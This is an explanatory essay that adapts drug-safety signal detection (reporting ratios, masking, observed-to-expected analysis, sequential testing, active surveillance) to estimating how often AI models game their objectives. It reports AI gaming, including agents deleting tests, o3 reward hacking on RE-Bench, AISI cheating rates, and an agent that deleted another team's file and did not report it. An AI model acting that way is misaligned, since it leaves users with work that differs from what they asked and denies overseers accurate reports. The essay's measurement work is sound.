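For the first pair, one report is about four times as likely if the true ratio is 10 as if it is 1. The starting odds are 99 to 1 against a ratio of 10, so this weak evidence raises its probability only to about 4%. The estimate, which is the geometric mean of the two possible ratios weighted by their probabilities, is about 1.1. For the second pair, ten reports are more than a million times as likely if the true ratio is 10 as if it is 1, so the estimate stays at 10.0.

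The real method replaces the two fixed values with two overlapping distributions, which it fits to all the pairs at once. Cutroneo and colleagues give the usual threshold for a flag as a lower limit of at least 2 on a 90% interval. According to MHRA slides, the FDA and the MHRA use the EBGM, which replaced the PRR at the MHRA. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses a Bayesian version of the IC, and the Netherlands and the EU database use the ROR.

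It helps to check which version of "EBGM" a published study uses. The formula in *A real-world study of ublituximab* is observed reports divided by expected reports, with no shrinkage.

Newer methods focus less on whether a pair passes a threshold and more on the size of its ratio. Tan and colleagues give the example of two pairs with estimated ratios of about 1.5, one with an interval from 1.05 to 4.95 and the other from 1.45 to 1.65. A simple flag would treat them alike, although the second estimate is much more precise.

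Estimating how much to shrink requires a large table. A collection with two models and two kinds of failure provides almost no data for this, and using an amount estimated from drug reports would assume that AI failures vary in the same way as side effects. Shrinkage also corrects only for chance variation. If every count in the example were 100 times larger, the estimates would barely shrink, and fixing B's other bugs would still raise its PRR from 2.0 to 5.0.

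### Masking

The ratios also depend on which other products are in the database. After the fixes, model B has 5 gaming reports out of 20, or 25%. If a model C with 100 gaming reports and 100 others is added, the comparison group becomes A and C together, with 110 gaming reports out of 400, or 27.5%. B's PRR then falls from 5.0 to 0.9 and the flag disappears, although B and its reports have not changed.

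Drug-safety specialists call this masking, or competition bias. Hammad and colleagues describe a newer drug hiding the signal for an older one with a similar use because the newer drug has a stronger link to the reaction. According to the MHRA's slides, high-profile safety issues can also cause masking, and the agency analyses vaccines separately because some reactions are over-represented among vaccine reports. In AI, reports about one notorious coding agent could hide gaming by all the others. Leaving out C's reports would bring back B's flag, but an analyst would have to suspect C first.

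A related problem affects products that supply much of the database. Van Holle and Bauchau (2014), in *The upper bound to the Relative Reporting Ratio*, explain that the IC and EBGM assume each product accounts for a negligible fraction of the reports. In the original example, Model A has 200 of the 250 reports, or 80%. Even if all 15 gaming reports were about A, the expected number would be 200 × 15 / 250, or 12, and the ratio of observed to expected would be 1.25. A model that supplies most of the reports in its collection could therefore never reach a ratio of 2, however often it gamed its objective. This limit is likely to affect AI collections, because a few popular products can supply most of the reports.

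### Different patients and different tasks

Some false signals arise because the people who take a drug differ from everyone else in the database. Reports once suggested that SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs, caused sudden kidney injury. Hammad and colleagues say that the signal disappeared when researchers compared the drugs with alternative treatments instead of the whole database, and that later studies suggested the drugs may protect the kidneys. They also say that an FDA investigation and later population studies did not support an apparent link between statins and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease.

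The AI equivalent of a patient's disease is the task. A coding agent that has tests to pass has many chances to game them, and a model that summarises emails has few. Suppose we split the original reports on A and B by task:

| | Coding: gaming / all reports | Writing: gaming / all reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 / 45 | 1 / 155 | 10 / 200 |
| Model B | 5 / 25 | 0 / 25 | 5 / 50 |

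Gaming makes up 20% of the coding reports for both models, so B's PRR for coding is 1.0. B's overall PRR was 2.0 because coding makes up a larger share of its reports. Splitting the data by task only works if the reports mention the task, and it leaves even smaller counts in each cell.

Hammad and colleagues also describe signal leakage, in which a drug is blamed for a reaction caused by another drug the patient was taking. An AI model can likewise be blamed for gaming caused by its surroundings. If B's users mostly run it inside an agent program with instructions to make tests pass at any cost, the reported gaming may be due more to the program than to B.

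### Whether the ratios track risk

Loke and colleagues describe two comparisons of these ratios with relative risks from formal studies, with different results. Macia-Martinez and colleagues took 15 drug-reaction pairs that had already led to regulatory action in Europe and found a significant correlation between disproportionality and the relative risk in observational studies. Beau-Lejdstrom and colleagues began with 150 randomly chosen drugs from the US database. They could match 125 adverse effects of six drugs to systematic reviews, and found only a weak correlation.

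The choice of pairs probably explains some of the disagreement. The 15 pairs were all well-established reactions, so the first study left out every case where a drug had a high ratio but did no harm. Its result suggests that, among real reactions, larger ratios tend to go with larger risks. The second study is closer to the situation of someone looking at a new flag, who doesn't yet know whether the reaction is real. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, say that such correlations tend to be inflated, particularly when researchers have not dealt with biases, and vary greatly between drugs and reactions.

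Even a strong correlation between proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) and true relative risks would not make a PRR a reliable estimate of relative risk. The correlation would be perfect if every PRR were ten times the true relative risk, even though every estimate would be wrong.

A recent analysis of diabetes and weight-loss drugs shows how far the ratios can mislead. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, calculated RORs for pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, from 18.3 million FAERS reports. They included two other kinds of diabetes treatment, metformin and SGLT2 inhibitors, as benchmarks:

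| Drug | Pancreatitis reports | ROR |
|---|---|---|
| Liraglutide | 2,891 | 28.5 |
| Semaglutide | 1,579 | 8.7 |
| Dulaglutide | 1,556 | 6.7 |
| Metformin | 954 | 4.2 |
| SGLT2 inhibitors | 1,136 | 3.8 |
| Tirzepatide | 1,093 | 3.3 |

Wu and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare the drugs' risks, and their other results give good reasons not to. Such a comparison would suggest that tirzepatide is safer for the pancreas than metformin, and that liraglutide is almost nine times as dangerous as tirzepatide.

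One reason is who sent in the reports. For liraglutide, the ROR was 51.8 in reports from health professionals and 11.6 in reports from consumers. Consumers sent 91% of the pancreatitis reports about tirzepatide but only 18% of those about liraglutide. Tirzepatide's total number of reports, calculated back from the published ICs, was also about three times liraglutide's, which makes pancreatitis a smaller share of the total.

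The patients' illness probably matters too. Both benchmarks had raised ratios for pancreatitis, which would make sense if some of the excess came from diabetes. Wu and colleagues also compared brands that contain the same active ingredient but are sold for different conditions. Tirzepatide, for example, is sold as Mounjaro for diabetes and as Zepbound for obesity. The pancreatitis signal was weaker for the obesity brands than for the diabetes brands.

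The mix of reports in an AI collection could also depend on who uses each system. Professional programmers might report gaming by a coding agent but seldom its spelling mistakes, while casual users might do the reverse. A model popular with professionals would then have a higher proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for gaming, even if both groups saw the same behaviour.

### The READUS-PV guideline

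Anyone can now download report data and compute these ratios in seconds with an online calculator. Fusaroli and colleagues say the number of published analyses has grown almost exponentially since 2017. They cite an estimate that more than 66% of these analyses over-interpret their findings, by claiming that the drug caused the reaction, calculating incidence from reports alone, or giving clinical advice that the data don't support. More than 75% leave out details needed to repeat the work.

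The description of a ratio can mislead even when the calculation is correct. Zyryanov, Terehina and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*, used Russia's national database to calculate ratios for the ten drugs with the most reports of severe skin reactions. They describe the diabetes drug linagliptin as having the strongest association, with a PRR of 15.4. Linagliptin could come first because it causes many skin reactions or because the database holds few reports of anything else about it, but a doctor could easily read the result as a ranking of danger.

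The 2024 READUS-PV guideline was a response to papers like these. A group of 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on a checklist of 14 items, plus four for the abstract. Under the checklist, researchers should explain why the analysis is needed, define the cases and the comparison group, justify their choices, and say whether they read the individual reports. They should also discuss the limitations and what the results mean for practice.

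The guideline covers how to report an analysis, not how to do one. Hammad and colleagues welcome it but note that nobody has shown that it reduces false alarms, and they want regulators to lead an effort to set standards for checking signals before publication. Wu and colleagues followed the checklist and state in their abstract that the signals cannot be used to estimate incidence or prove causality. This is clearer than much of the earlier literature, but readers could still use the table to rank the drugs.

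The same mistake would be easy to make with AI models. A PRR of 5.0 means that gaming makes up five times as large a share of B's reports as of A's. It does not show that B is five times as likely to game its objective, which is a claim about risk and needs other evidence.

### What an AI collection would need

Drug reports need a lot of preparation before this kind of analysis. Wu and colleagues removed about 3.4 million duplicate records, matched brand names and misspellings to active ingredients, and defined pancreatitis by three terms from the MedDRA dictionary. A collection of AI gaming cases would need similar preparation.

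First, the comparison would need a consistent way of coding failures. Suppose one person sorts the reports on A and another sorts those on B, and the second counts five borderline bugs as gaming. B then has 10 gaming reports and 40 others, instead of 5 and 45. Its PRR doubles to 4.0 and chi-squared rises to about 12, so the rule flags B because of how one person sorted five reports. The same coders should sort both sets of reports, ideally without seeing the model's name.

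Second, each report would have to identify the model. A user who posts "my coding agent deleted the tests" may name the product but not the model inside it, or the model but not the version. If a model is updated under the same name, two quite different systems could end up in one row of the table. Reports would also need to list the agent program and its tools, for the same reason that a drug report should list the patient's other medicines. Some pairs of model and behavior will also be impossible. For example, a model that cannot open files cannot delete a test, so a count of zero in that cell is not evidence about its tendency to game.

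Third, the collection would need reports of other failures, gathered in the same way. Most existing collections don't meet this requirement. Krakovna's list contains only gaming, so it has no numbers for the "other failures" column. The AI Incident Database covers many kinds of harm but would miss most gaming. The search used to collect scheming-related posts from X would have left out most reports of routine mistakes. Adding ordinary mistakes from a different source would not help much, because the share of gaming would then depend on how hard someone had searched each source.

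A list of only gaming cases can still be used to compare kinds of gaming. Suppose 3 of B's 5 gaming reports (60%) involve deleted tests, compared with 2 of A's 10 (20%). The PRR for deleting tests is 3.0, but chi-squared is only 2.4, so the rule doesn't flag it. With more reports, a difference like this might lead B's developer to protect its test files. It would not show that B deletes tests more often than A, because the share would also be high if B rarely gamed in any other way.

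## Turning report counts into rates with usage data

In the running example, model A has one gaming report per million runs and model B has five, but B's users might be more likely to report gaming. Drug-safety specialists have the same problem, and have worked out what a reporting rate can show when nobody knows what fraction of cases gets reported.

### Reports per patient or dose

The FDA's 2005 guidance for drug companies, *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment*, recommends dividing the number of spontaneous US reports by an estimate of how many people in the country took the product, or the total time they took it. It recommends using prescriptions or kilograms sold only if companies can't estimate the number of patients. If the daily dose is one gram, a kilogram could supply a thousand people for a day or three people for most of a year.

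Even a count of patients may include people who took too little of the drug to be at risk, and it may not show which illness each patient had. Because both the reports and the patient numbers are uncertain, the FDA regards comparisons between reporting rates as mainly useful for generating hypotheses.

A very large difference can still be persuasive. The statin cerivastatin left the world market in 2001 because of deaths from rhabdomyolysis, or muscle breakdown. *Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System and Animal Experiments* cites reviews of FAERS reports that put the death rate at 16 to 86 times the rates for other statins. If doctors had reported more than one in 16 of the deaths linked to the other drugs, differences in reporting alone could not have produced a 16-fold gap, even if every cerivastatin death was reported. However, gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats,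 may have contributed to some of the deaths, since the patient was also taking it in 12 of the 31 reported cases.

### Comparing reports with the cases expected anyway

An observed-to-expected analysis compares the number of reports after a vaccine or drug with the number of cases that would have occurred without it. For a vaccine, the expected number is:

**expected cases = doses × length of risk window × background incidence**

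The risk window is the period after a dose in which the vaccine could plausibly cause the illness. Suppose 3 million people each get one dose, the risk window is four weeks (about 1/13 of a year), and the illness normally affects 5.2 people per 100,000 each year. We would expect about 12 cases in the window by coincidence.

If 24 reports arrive, the ratio of observed to expected is 2. Under-reporting can't explain the excess. If the 24 reports are genuine and separate, there were at least 24 cases, and counting any unreported ones would raise the ratio. The FDA therefore says that a reporting rate above the background rate may, in some cases, strongly indicate that the true incidence is high enough to be of concern.

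If only 10 reports arrive, the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.83, but this is not reassuring because doctors may not have reported every case. If they reported half the cases, there were 20 and the true ratio is 1.7. If they reported a quarter, there were 40 and it is 3.3. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, 2025) describes how COVID-19 vaccine makers repeated their calculations with these two reporting fractions to account for missing reports.

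An overall ratio can also hide a group at high risk. Suppose 5 of the 10 reports are about young men, who account for 2 of the 12 expected cases. Their ratio is 2.5, while everyone else's is 0.5.

Something similar happened with myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. According to Serradell and colleagues, the manufacturers tracked it from the start, but their initial ratios weren't raised. The first warning came from Israel's health ministry, which noticed cases in young men soon after vaccination. CDC's *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report* (2021) for 17 May found that myocarditis reports in American monitoring systems had not differed from expected baseline rates. A week later, the group reported more cases than expected in VAERS among people aged 16 to 24 after their second dose. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses health records, did not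 yet show a difference.

A ratio above 1 can also be a false alarm. Publicity, duplicates and mistaken diagnoses all raise the observed number, and the background rate may not suit the people vaccinated. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested comparisons with past rates in large health databases, using outcomes that the vaccines do not cause. Most analyses wrongly flagged between 20% and 100% of these outcomes. Adjusting for age and sex reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

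The observed and expected counts also have to use the same case definition. Serradell and colleagues describe a regulator that asked for a search on multisystem inflammatory syndrome, a rare condition that can follow COVID-19, to include related terms such as sepsis. The syndrome affects 0.5 to 2 children per 100,000 a year after infection, while sepsis affects 300 to 600 adults per 100,000. The ratio of observed to expected cases would not be meaningful if only one of the counts included sepsis.

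By late 2023, some manufacturers were calculating more than 600 ratios for a single report to regulators. Serradell and colleagues say that none of these calculations uncovered a new safety concern, although the method helped show which groups were at risk once someone had raised a concern. They work for the companies that had to do the calculations, so they have an interest in doing fewer of them. But they also reviewed the 2021 minutes of the EU's drug-safety committee and found that every signal in them had come from traditional methods, mostly individual reports.

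### What background could mean for gaming

An AI system can't game its objective unless someone uses it, whereas people can get myocarditis without a vaccine. The background rate of gaming is in this sense zero, so one verified case is more than expected. That comparison shows only that gaming is possible, so a useful one needs a different baseline.

One option is to compare the agents' rate of gaming with that of people doing the same job. Programmers sometimes delete a failing test or write the expected answer into the code, and a company could search its old records to see how often. The comparison would show whether replacing programmers with agents made the problem worse. It would not work for objectives that people never pursue, such as the score of a learned reward model.

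Another candidate for the background rate is the gaming rate of an earlier model doing the same tasks. Suppose its developer had checked complete logs and found gaming in 0.1% of runs. At that rate, model A's 10 million runs would contain 10,000 gaming events. Users reported 10, so the ratio of observed to expected is 0.001, even though A games ten times as often as the earlier model. When users report only 1 in 10,000 gaming events, the reporting rate will almost never exceed a background rate taken from logs.

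The method could work for rare and conspicuous behaviour. Suppose the earlier model deleted its test files in one run per 10 million. At that rate, we would expect 0.1 such events in model B's million runs. If three of B's five gaming reports describe deleted tests and investigators verify all three, B deleted tests at least 30 times as often as expected, since users may not have reported every case.

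Comparing one set of reports with another avoids the mismatch between reports and logs. *Oral Adverse Events Following COVID-19 Vaccination* used reports after flu vaccines as its comparison because most mouth conditions had no background estimates. An analyst could similarly use the earlier model's reporting rate as the baseline. But under-reporting could then produce a ratio above 1, since users might have reported a smaller share of the earlier model's gaming.

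### How much over-representation can prove

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offer a way to handle unequal reporting when looking for groups of people whom a system harms more often than average, such as loan applicants whom a lender wrongly rejects. They assume that all reports go to a database about one system, and that the analyst knows what share of the system's users belongs to each group. They exclude catalogues of notable AI accidents, which don't meet these conditions. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) found no public reporting system of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

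The central quantity is the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of actual events. Unlike the reporting fraction, it includes false reports, so it can exceed 1. The analyst must assume a limit, b, on how far a group's ratio exceeds the average, but doesn't need to know the ratio for any group.

Suppose a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users. Dai and colleagues prove that its relative risk, meaning its incidence divided by the average incidence, is at least β/b:

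1. A group's reports per user equal its incidence times its report-to-incidence ratio. The same is true of the whole population.
2. Dividing the group's figure by the population's gives the relative risk times the group's report-to-incidence ratio relative to the average.
3. The same quotient is also the group's share of reports divided by its share of users, which is at least β.
4. The group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, so the relative risk times b is at least β. Dividing by b gives the result:

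**relative risk ≥ β / b**

For example, if a group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75 and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, its members suffer the harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average user.

The groups can be batches of a medicine instead of people, as Dai and colleagues mention, and AI models would work the same way if one database collected reports on all of them. Model B has 1 million of the 11 million runs, or 1/11, and 5 of the 15 gaming reports, or 1/3, so its β is (1/3) / (1/11), or about 3.7. If we assume B's report-to-incidence ratio is at most twice the average (b = 2), B's relative risk is at least about 1.8.

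The method compares B's rate with the average across all 11 million runs, including B's own. If B's rate is 1.8 times that average, A's must be slightly below the average, which makes B's rate 2.0 times A's. The true ratio in the example is 5, so the guaranteed minimum is cautious. The method can give only a minimum because it allows for unequal reporting.

The result depends on the assumption about b. If b could be as high as 3.7, the minimum falls to 1, and B may game no more often than A. This would happen if B's users were five times as likely as A's to report a gaming event. Measured reporting fractions for drugs and vaccines often differ by more than that.

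With only fifteen reports, the estimate is also imprecise. The 95% interval for B's true share of the reports runs from about 12% to 62%, which puts β between 1.3 and 6.8. With b = 2, the minimum relative risk could be from 0.65 to 3.4, so these data don't show that B is worse than average. If the collection held 150 reports and B still had a third of them, the low end of the range for the minimum relative risk would be about 1.4, which would be enough to show that B is worse than average.

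### Why absolute incidence needs more

Dai and colleagues also derive a minimum for a group's incidence itself. This requires assumptions about two reporting rates in the group, T and F, both relative to the average number of reports per user. T is how often members report when the harm has happened to them, and F is how often they report when it hasn't. T must be larger than F.

**incidence ≥ (β − F) / (T − F)**

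If β is 1.5, T is 2 and F is 1, at least half of the group has suffered the harm.

For model B, the average is 15 reports per 11 million runs, or 1.36 per million. Users report one gaming event in 10,000, or 100 per million, so T is 100 / 1.36, or about 73.3. There are no false reports, so F is 0, and the formula gives 3.67 / 73.3, or 5%, which is B's true gaming rate.

But calculating T required the reporting fraction. An analyst who guessed that users report one event in 1,000 would calculate a T of 733 and an incidence of 0.5%. The formula is another form of the reports equation, so it can't supply the missing reporting fraction.

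Dai and colleagues also consider the case where every group reports in the same way and nobody makes false reports. They say the incidence in the flagged group must then exceed the incidence in some other group by at least β − 1. This seems to be a slip, because for B it would mean a gap of 267 percentage points. Multiplying β − 1 by the average incidence (1.36% here) gives a minimum gap of 3.6 points. The true gap between B and A is 4 points.

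### Testing as the reports arrive

Someone running a database would want to check it after every report instead of waiting a year, but repeating an ordinary statistical test hundreds of times would eventually produce a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the analyst checks.

One test works like a series of bets. For each group, the analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the next report will come from that group, at odds that would be fair if the group's over-representation were exactly β. If the true over-representation is β or less, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, the chance that any group's stake wrongly reaches 290 is at most 29 / 290, or 10%.

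The analyst tests whether B is over-represented by more than a factor of 2 by comparing its share of reports with 2/11. Under the largest bet the method allows, each report about B multiplies the stake by 1.82 and each report about A multiplies it by 0.82. After 5 reports about B and 10 about A, the stake is about 2.7. With two models and a 10% limit on false alarms, the stake would have to reach 20, which would take about 46 reports in total at the same mix.

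Dai and colleagues reran VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination in the order in which they had arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and estimated each group's share of vaccinations from national figures. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the test and on β:

| Test | β = 2 | β = 2.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
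| Z-test with an approximate guarantee | 34 (22 February 2021) | 49 (10 March) | 70 (30 March) |
| Z-test with an exact guarantee | 69 (28 March) | 74 (31 March) | 111 (20 April) |
| Betting test | 61 (23 March) | 69 (28 March) | 80 (5 April) |

The Z-tests flag a group when its report count is too far above the number predicted from β. Even the slowest result came almost four weeks before the CDC group noted that myocarditis reports had not differed from expected rates. The rerun compared groups within the reports, so under-reporting that affected all groups equally cancelled out. It does not cancel out in an observed-to-expected analysis, which compares reports with actual cases.

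The early dates partly reflect hindsight, because Dai and colleagues already knew to look at myocarditis, though they suggest that case studies published in early 2021 could have pointed someone to it at the time. The public figures gave vaccinations by age and by sex but not by both together, so the researchers multiplied the two shares to estimate the combined groups. Young men also get myocarditis more often than other people even without a vaccine, so they would be somewhat over-represented anyway. Establishing the vaccine's role therefore required evidence beyond the test, which only identified who was affected.

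A second experiment shows that differences in how groups report can produce misleading alarms. Dai and colleagues took real US mortgage decisions and simulated complaints from rejected applicants, counting a rejection as harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt. In one simulation, applicants in worse financial shape were more likely to complain, and one group's report-to-incidence ratio reached 2.7 times the average. With β set at 1.6, the faster Z-test raised an alarm after 271 reports on average. The groups it flagged did complain more than their share, but their average relative risk was only 1.05.

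### A framework that allows for no answer

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, use usage data to judge whether a harm is becoming more common per use. They start with a four-part question, called SORT, that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. For gaming, the question might be: among runs of model B (subject) in which the agent can edit the tests that determine its success (opportunity), how many involve changing a test to make it pass (risk event) each month (timeframe)?

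The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | Mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | A combination of partial sources | User numbers multiplied by a survey result |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts | A panel's estimate |
| 4 | None good enough, so the analyst abstains | Experts can't agree |

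The rule is to abstain if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The possible gaming rates behind A's ten reports spanned a factor of 1,000, so someone with only those reports would have to abstain.

If both trends are clear, the result falls into one of four categories. For example, a harm is "escalating" if both exposure and harm per use are rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals because a constant bias cancels out. If a database misses 99% of cases in both years, the ratio between the years is still right. But the share of cases that goes unreported often changes, especially after publicity.

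In their main case study, they ask how many conversations about suicide or self-harm between US users and chatbots included a response that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. They searched the AI Incident Database with a language model and found two matching entries for 2024, with a total count of two, and 12 for 2025, with a total count between 10,014 and 110,025.

Almost all of that increase came from two composite entries that each covered thousands of cases. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters across several platforms. Because of these two entries, the count of harms rose at least 5,000-fold while the number of entries rose sixfold. Under the search tool's rule, the analyst should not infer a trend if either period has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had only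 two entries. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless describe the database counts as consistent with the direction of their main estimate.

That estimate came from usage data. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published test results for how well its models respond. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to all chatbots and both years:

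| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

They classify the trend as mitigating, with a weight of 59%, against 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating. The fall from 60% to 33% depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests, in which newer models gave fewer undesired responses. Those tests used "challenging" conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The fall was also smaller if other companies' chatbots did not improve in the same way. Incident reports had no effect on the result.

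The method works better when someone has to report every event. US regulators require reports of certain crashes involving self-driving cars, and the number of reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so reported crashes fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The 2025 mileage is uncertain because it depends on Waymo's share of all self-driving miles, which they estimated by averaging two figures, 49% and 68%. Using either figure alone would give between about 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles, still below the 2024 rate.

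By contrast, they found no basis for classifying wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. The public record includes a few cases a year and about 60,000 searches by federal agencies, but state and local police, who do most of the searching, publish no comparable total. A public collection of gaming cases would probably also lack a complete count of uses.

### Choosing a unit of exposure

An analyst who has usage data for AI systems still has to decide what to count. Four candidates are runs, tasks, tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) and training runs:

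| Unit | Closest drug equivalent | Who holds the figures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Dose | Companies that operate agents | Retries add runs without adding work |
| Task | Patient | Customers and some agent companies | People divide work into tasks differently |
| Token | Kilogram sold | Companies that host models | Wordy models appear safer |
| Training run | Manufactured batch | Developers and researchers | Many failed experiments stay unpublished |

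The choice of denominator can change how two models compare. Suppose two models each do 10,000 tasks and game their objective in 100 of them. The first finishes each task in one run of 10,000 tokens. The second takes four runs per task, each using 25,000 tokens. Both game 1% of tasks, but the second model's rate is a quarter of the first's per run and a tenth per token.

For most users, a rate per task is the most useful, because they want to know how likely finished work is to differ from what they asked for. A rate per training run is better for behaviour that a system learns once and then repeats. For the Coast Runners agent, a rate per training run would show how often this way of training an agent goes wrong, while a rate per race would mostly show how long the researchers left it running.

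Whatever the unit of usage, the analyst should leave out of the denominator any usage in which gaming was impossible, just as a drug company would ideally leave out patients who were never at risk. Suppose model A games its objective in 1% of all runs and model B in 5%, but gaming is possible in only 4% of A's runs and 20% of B's. Both models then game 25% of the runs in which they could, and B's higher overall rate comes entirely from the tasks people give it. Token counts from a hosting company would not show this, because the analyst needs to know what the task was to tell whether gaming was possible.

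Nobody has complete usage figures for models that people download and run on their own computers. Download counts, like counts of vaccine doses shipped, don't measure use, because one person might never run the model while another runs it millions of times.

Usage data can also disappear if whoever publishes them decides to stop. US health authorities stopped updating their public counts of COVID-19 vaccinations in May 2023, and the EU's disease agency stopped soon afterwards. According to Serradell and colleagues, some manufacturers then left newer reports out of their analyses, while others went back to estimates based on insurance claims or doses distributed.

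AI developers may not want to reveal how many runs they sell. The method Dai and colleagues propose needs only each model's share of total runs. For model B, 1/11 of runs and 1/3 of gaming reports give the same β whether there were 11 million runs or 11 billion. Developers would still have to count runs in the same way, since if one developer counted every retry as a run, its models would appear to have a larger share of use and therefore a lower β.

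## Counting gaming in a defined set of runs

The methods described so far all rely on reports that someone chose to send. In active surveillance, investigators instead look for events in a population of known size. They divide the number of events they find by the population size to get an incidence, so they don't need to know the reporting fraction.

### How drug safety counts events

William Inman, who listed doctors' reasons for not reporting, also set up a system that did not rely on doctors volunteering suspicions. It was called prescription-event monitoring and began in England in the early 1980s. Inman's research unit obtained details of the first prescriptions that family doctors wrote for a new drug, often for 10,000 patients or more. Months later, the unit sent each doctor a form asking for every health event in the patient's notes since the prescription, whether or not the doctor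 blamed the drug. Even a broken leg counted, since the drug might have made the patient dizzy.

Suppose 10,000 patients take a new drug for a month, and their doctors record dizziness 60 times. Over the next 40,000 patient-months, they record it 100 times. The rates are 6 and 2.5 per 1,000 patient-months, which suggests that starting the drug causes some of the dizziness. Doctors usually returned little more than half of the forms, which was the method's main weakness because the patients on the missing forms may have fared differently.

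Newer systems, such as the Vaccine Safety Datalink, search electronic records. The FDA's Sentinel system does something similar for drugs, mostly with insurance claims. Sentinel's partners keep their own patients' records, convert them to a common format, run the FDA's program on them and send back the totals. A claim shows what a doctor billed for, which is not always what the patient had, so researchers often check a sample against medical notes.

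### A seizure signal and a bleeding signal

In the 2010–11 flu season, US analysts noticed that febrile seizures (convulsions brought on by fever) made up an unusually large share of the VAERS reports about one flu vaccine in young children. Researchers at the Vaccine Safety Datalink compared children's seizure rates on the day of vaccination and the day after with their rates two to three weeks later. The rate just after vaccination was 2.4 times as high for a flu vaccine (95% interval 1.2 to 4.7), 2.5 times for a pneumococcal vaccine, and 5.9 times when children had both at one visit. At 16 months, the age of greatest risk, the two together caused about 45 extra seizures per 100,000 children.

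The study confirmed the signal and also found that a second vaccine contributed about as much as the one in the reports.

A signal about dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, turned out differently. After the FDA approved it in 2010, the agency received many reports of serious and sometimes fatal bleeding. All such drugs cause bleeding, so the question was whether dabigatran caused more than warfarin, the older alternative. The FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to count bleeds in new users of each drug who had an irregular heartbeat:

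| | Dabigatran | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Stomach and bowel bleeds | 16 | 160 |
| Rate per 100,000 days of use | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Bleeds inside the skull | 8 | 109 |
| Rate per 100,000 days of use | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Both rates were lower for dabigatran. The likely explanation for the reports is that doctors noticed and reported bleeding with a new drug but seldom reported it with warfarin, which has been known for decades to cause bleeding.

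The FDA had not adjusted these counts for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of about 134,000 Medicare patients made those adjustments and found that bleeding inside the skull was 66% less common with dabigatran, but major stomach and bowel bleeding was 28% more common. Knowing the denominator removes the problem of unreported cases, but the groups still have to be comparable.

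### Inspecting every run

For AI, the population can be a fixed set of runs. Testers choose the tasks, run the model on each one a set number of times and inspect every log, including those from runs nobody would have complained about. If they find gaming in 12 of 1,000 runs, the rate is 1.2% for that model on those tasks.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published some of the earliest figures of this kind in June 2025. OpenAI's model o3 engaged in reward hacking, another name for gaming, in 39 of 128 runs (30.5%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR attributed the gap to o3 being able to see the whole scoring function in the RE-Bench tasks. Pooling the two sets gives a rate of 3.9%, which is far from the rate in either set.

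The AI security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Its gaming figure covers 20 models and is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

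The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempted cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, based on 475 runs per model.

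| Test | Model | Size of test | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, RE-Bench | o3 | 128 runs | 30.4% |
| METR, HCAST | o3 | 1,087 runs | 0.7% |
| AISI | GPT-5.4 | 475 runs | 14.1% |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 475 runs | 12.6% |
| AISI | Claude Opus 4.7 | 475 runs | 9.1% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra | 25 scenarios | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan | Claude Fable 5.2 | 25 scenarios | 4.1% |
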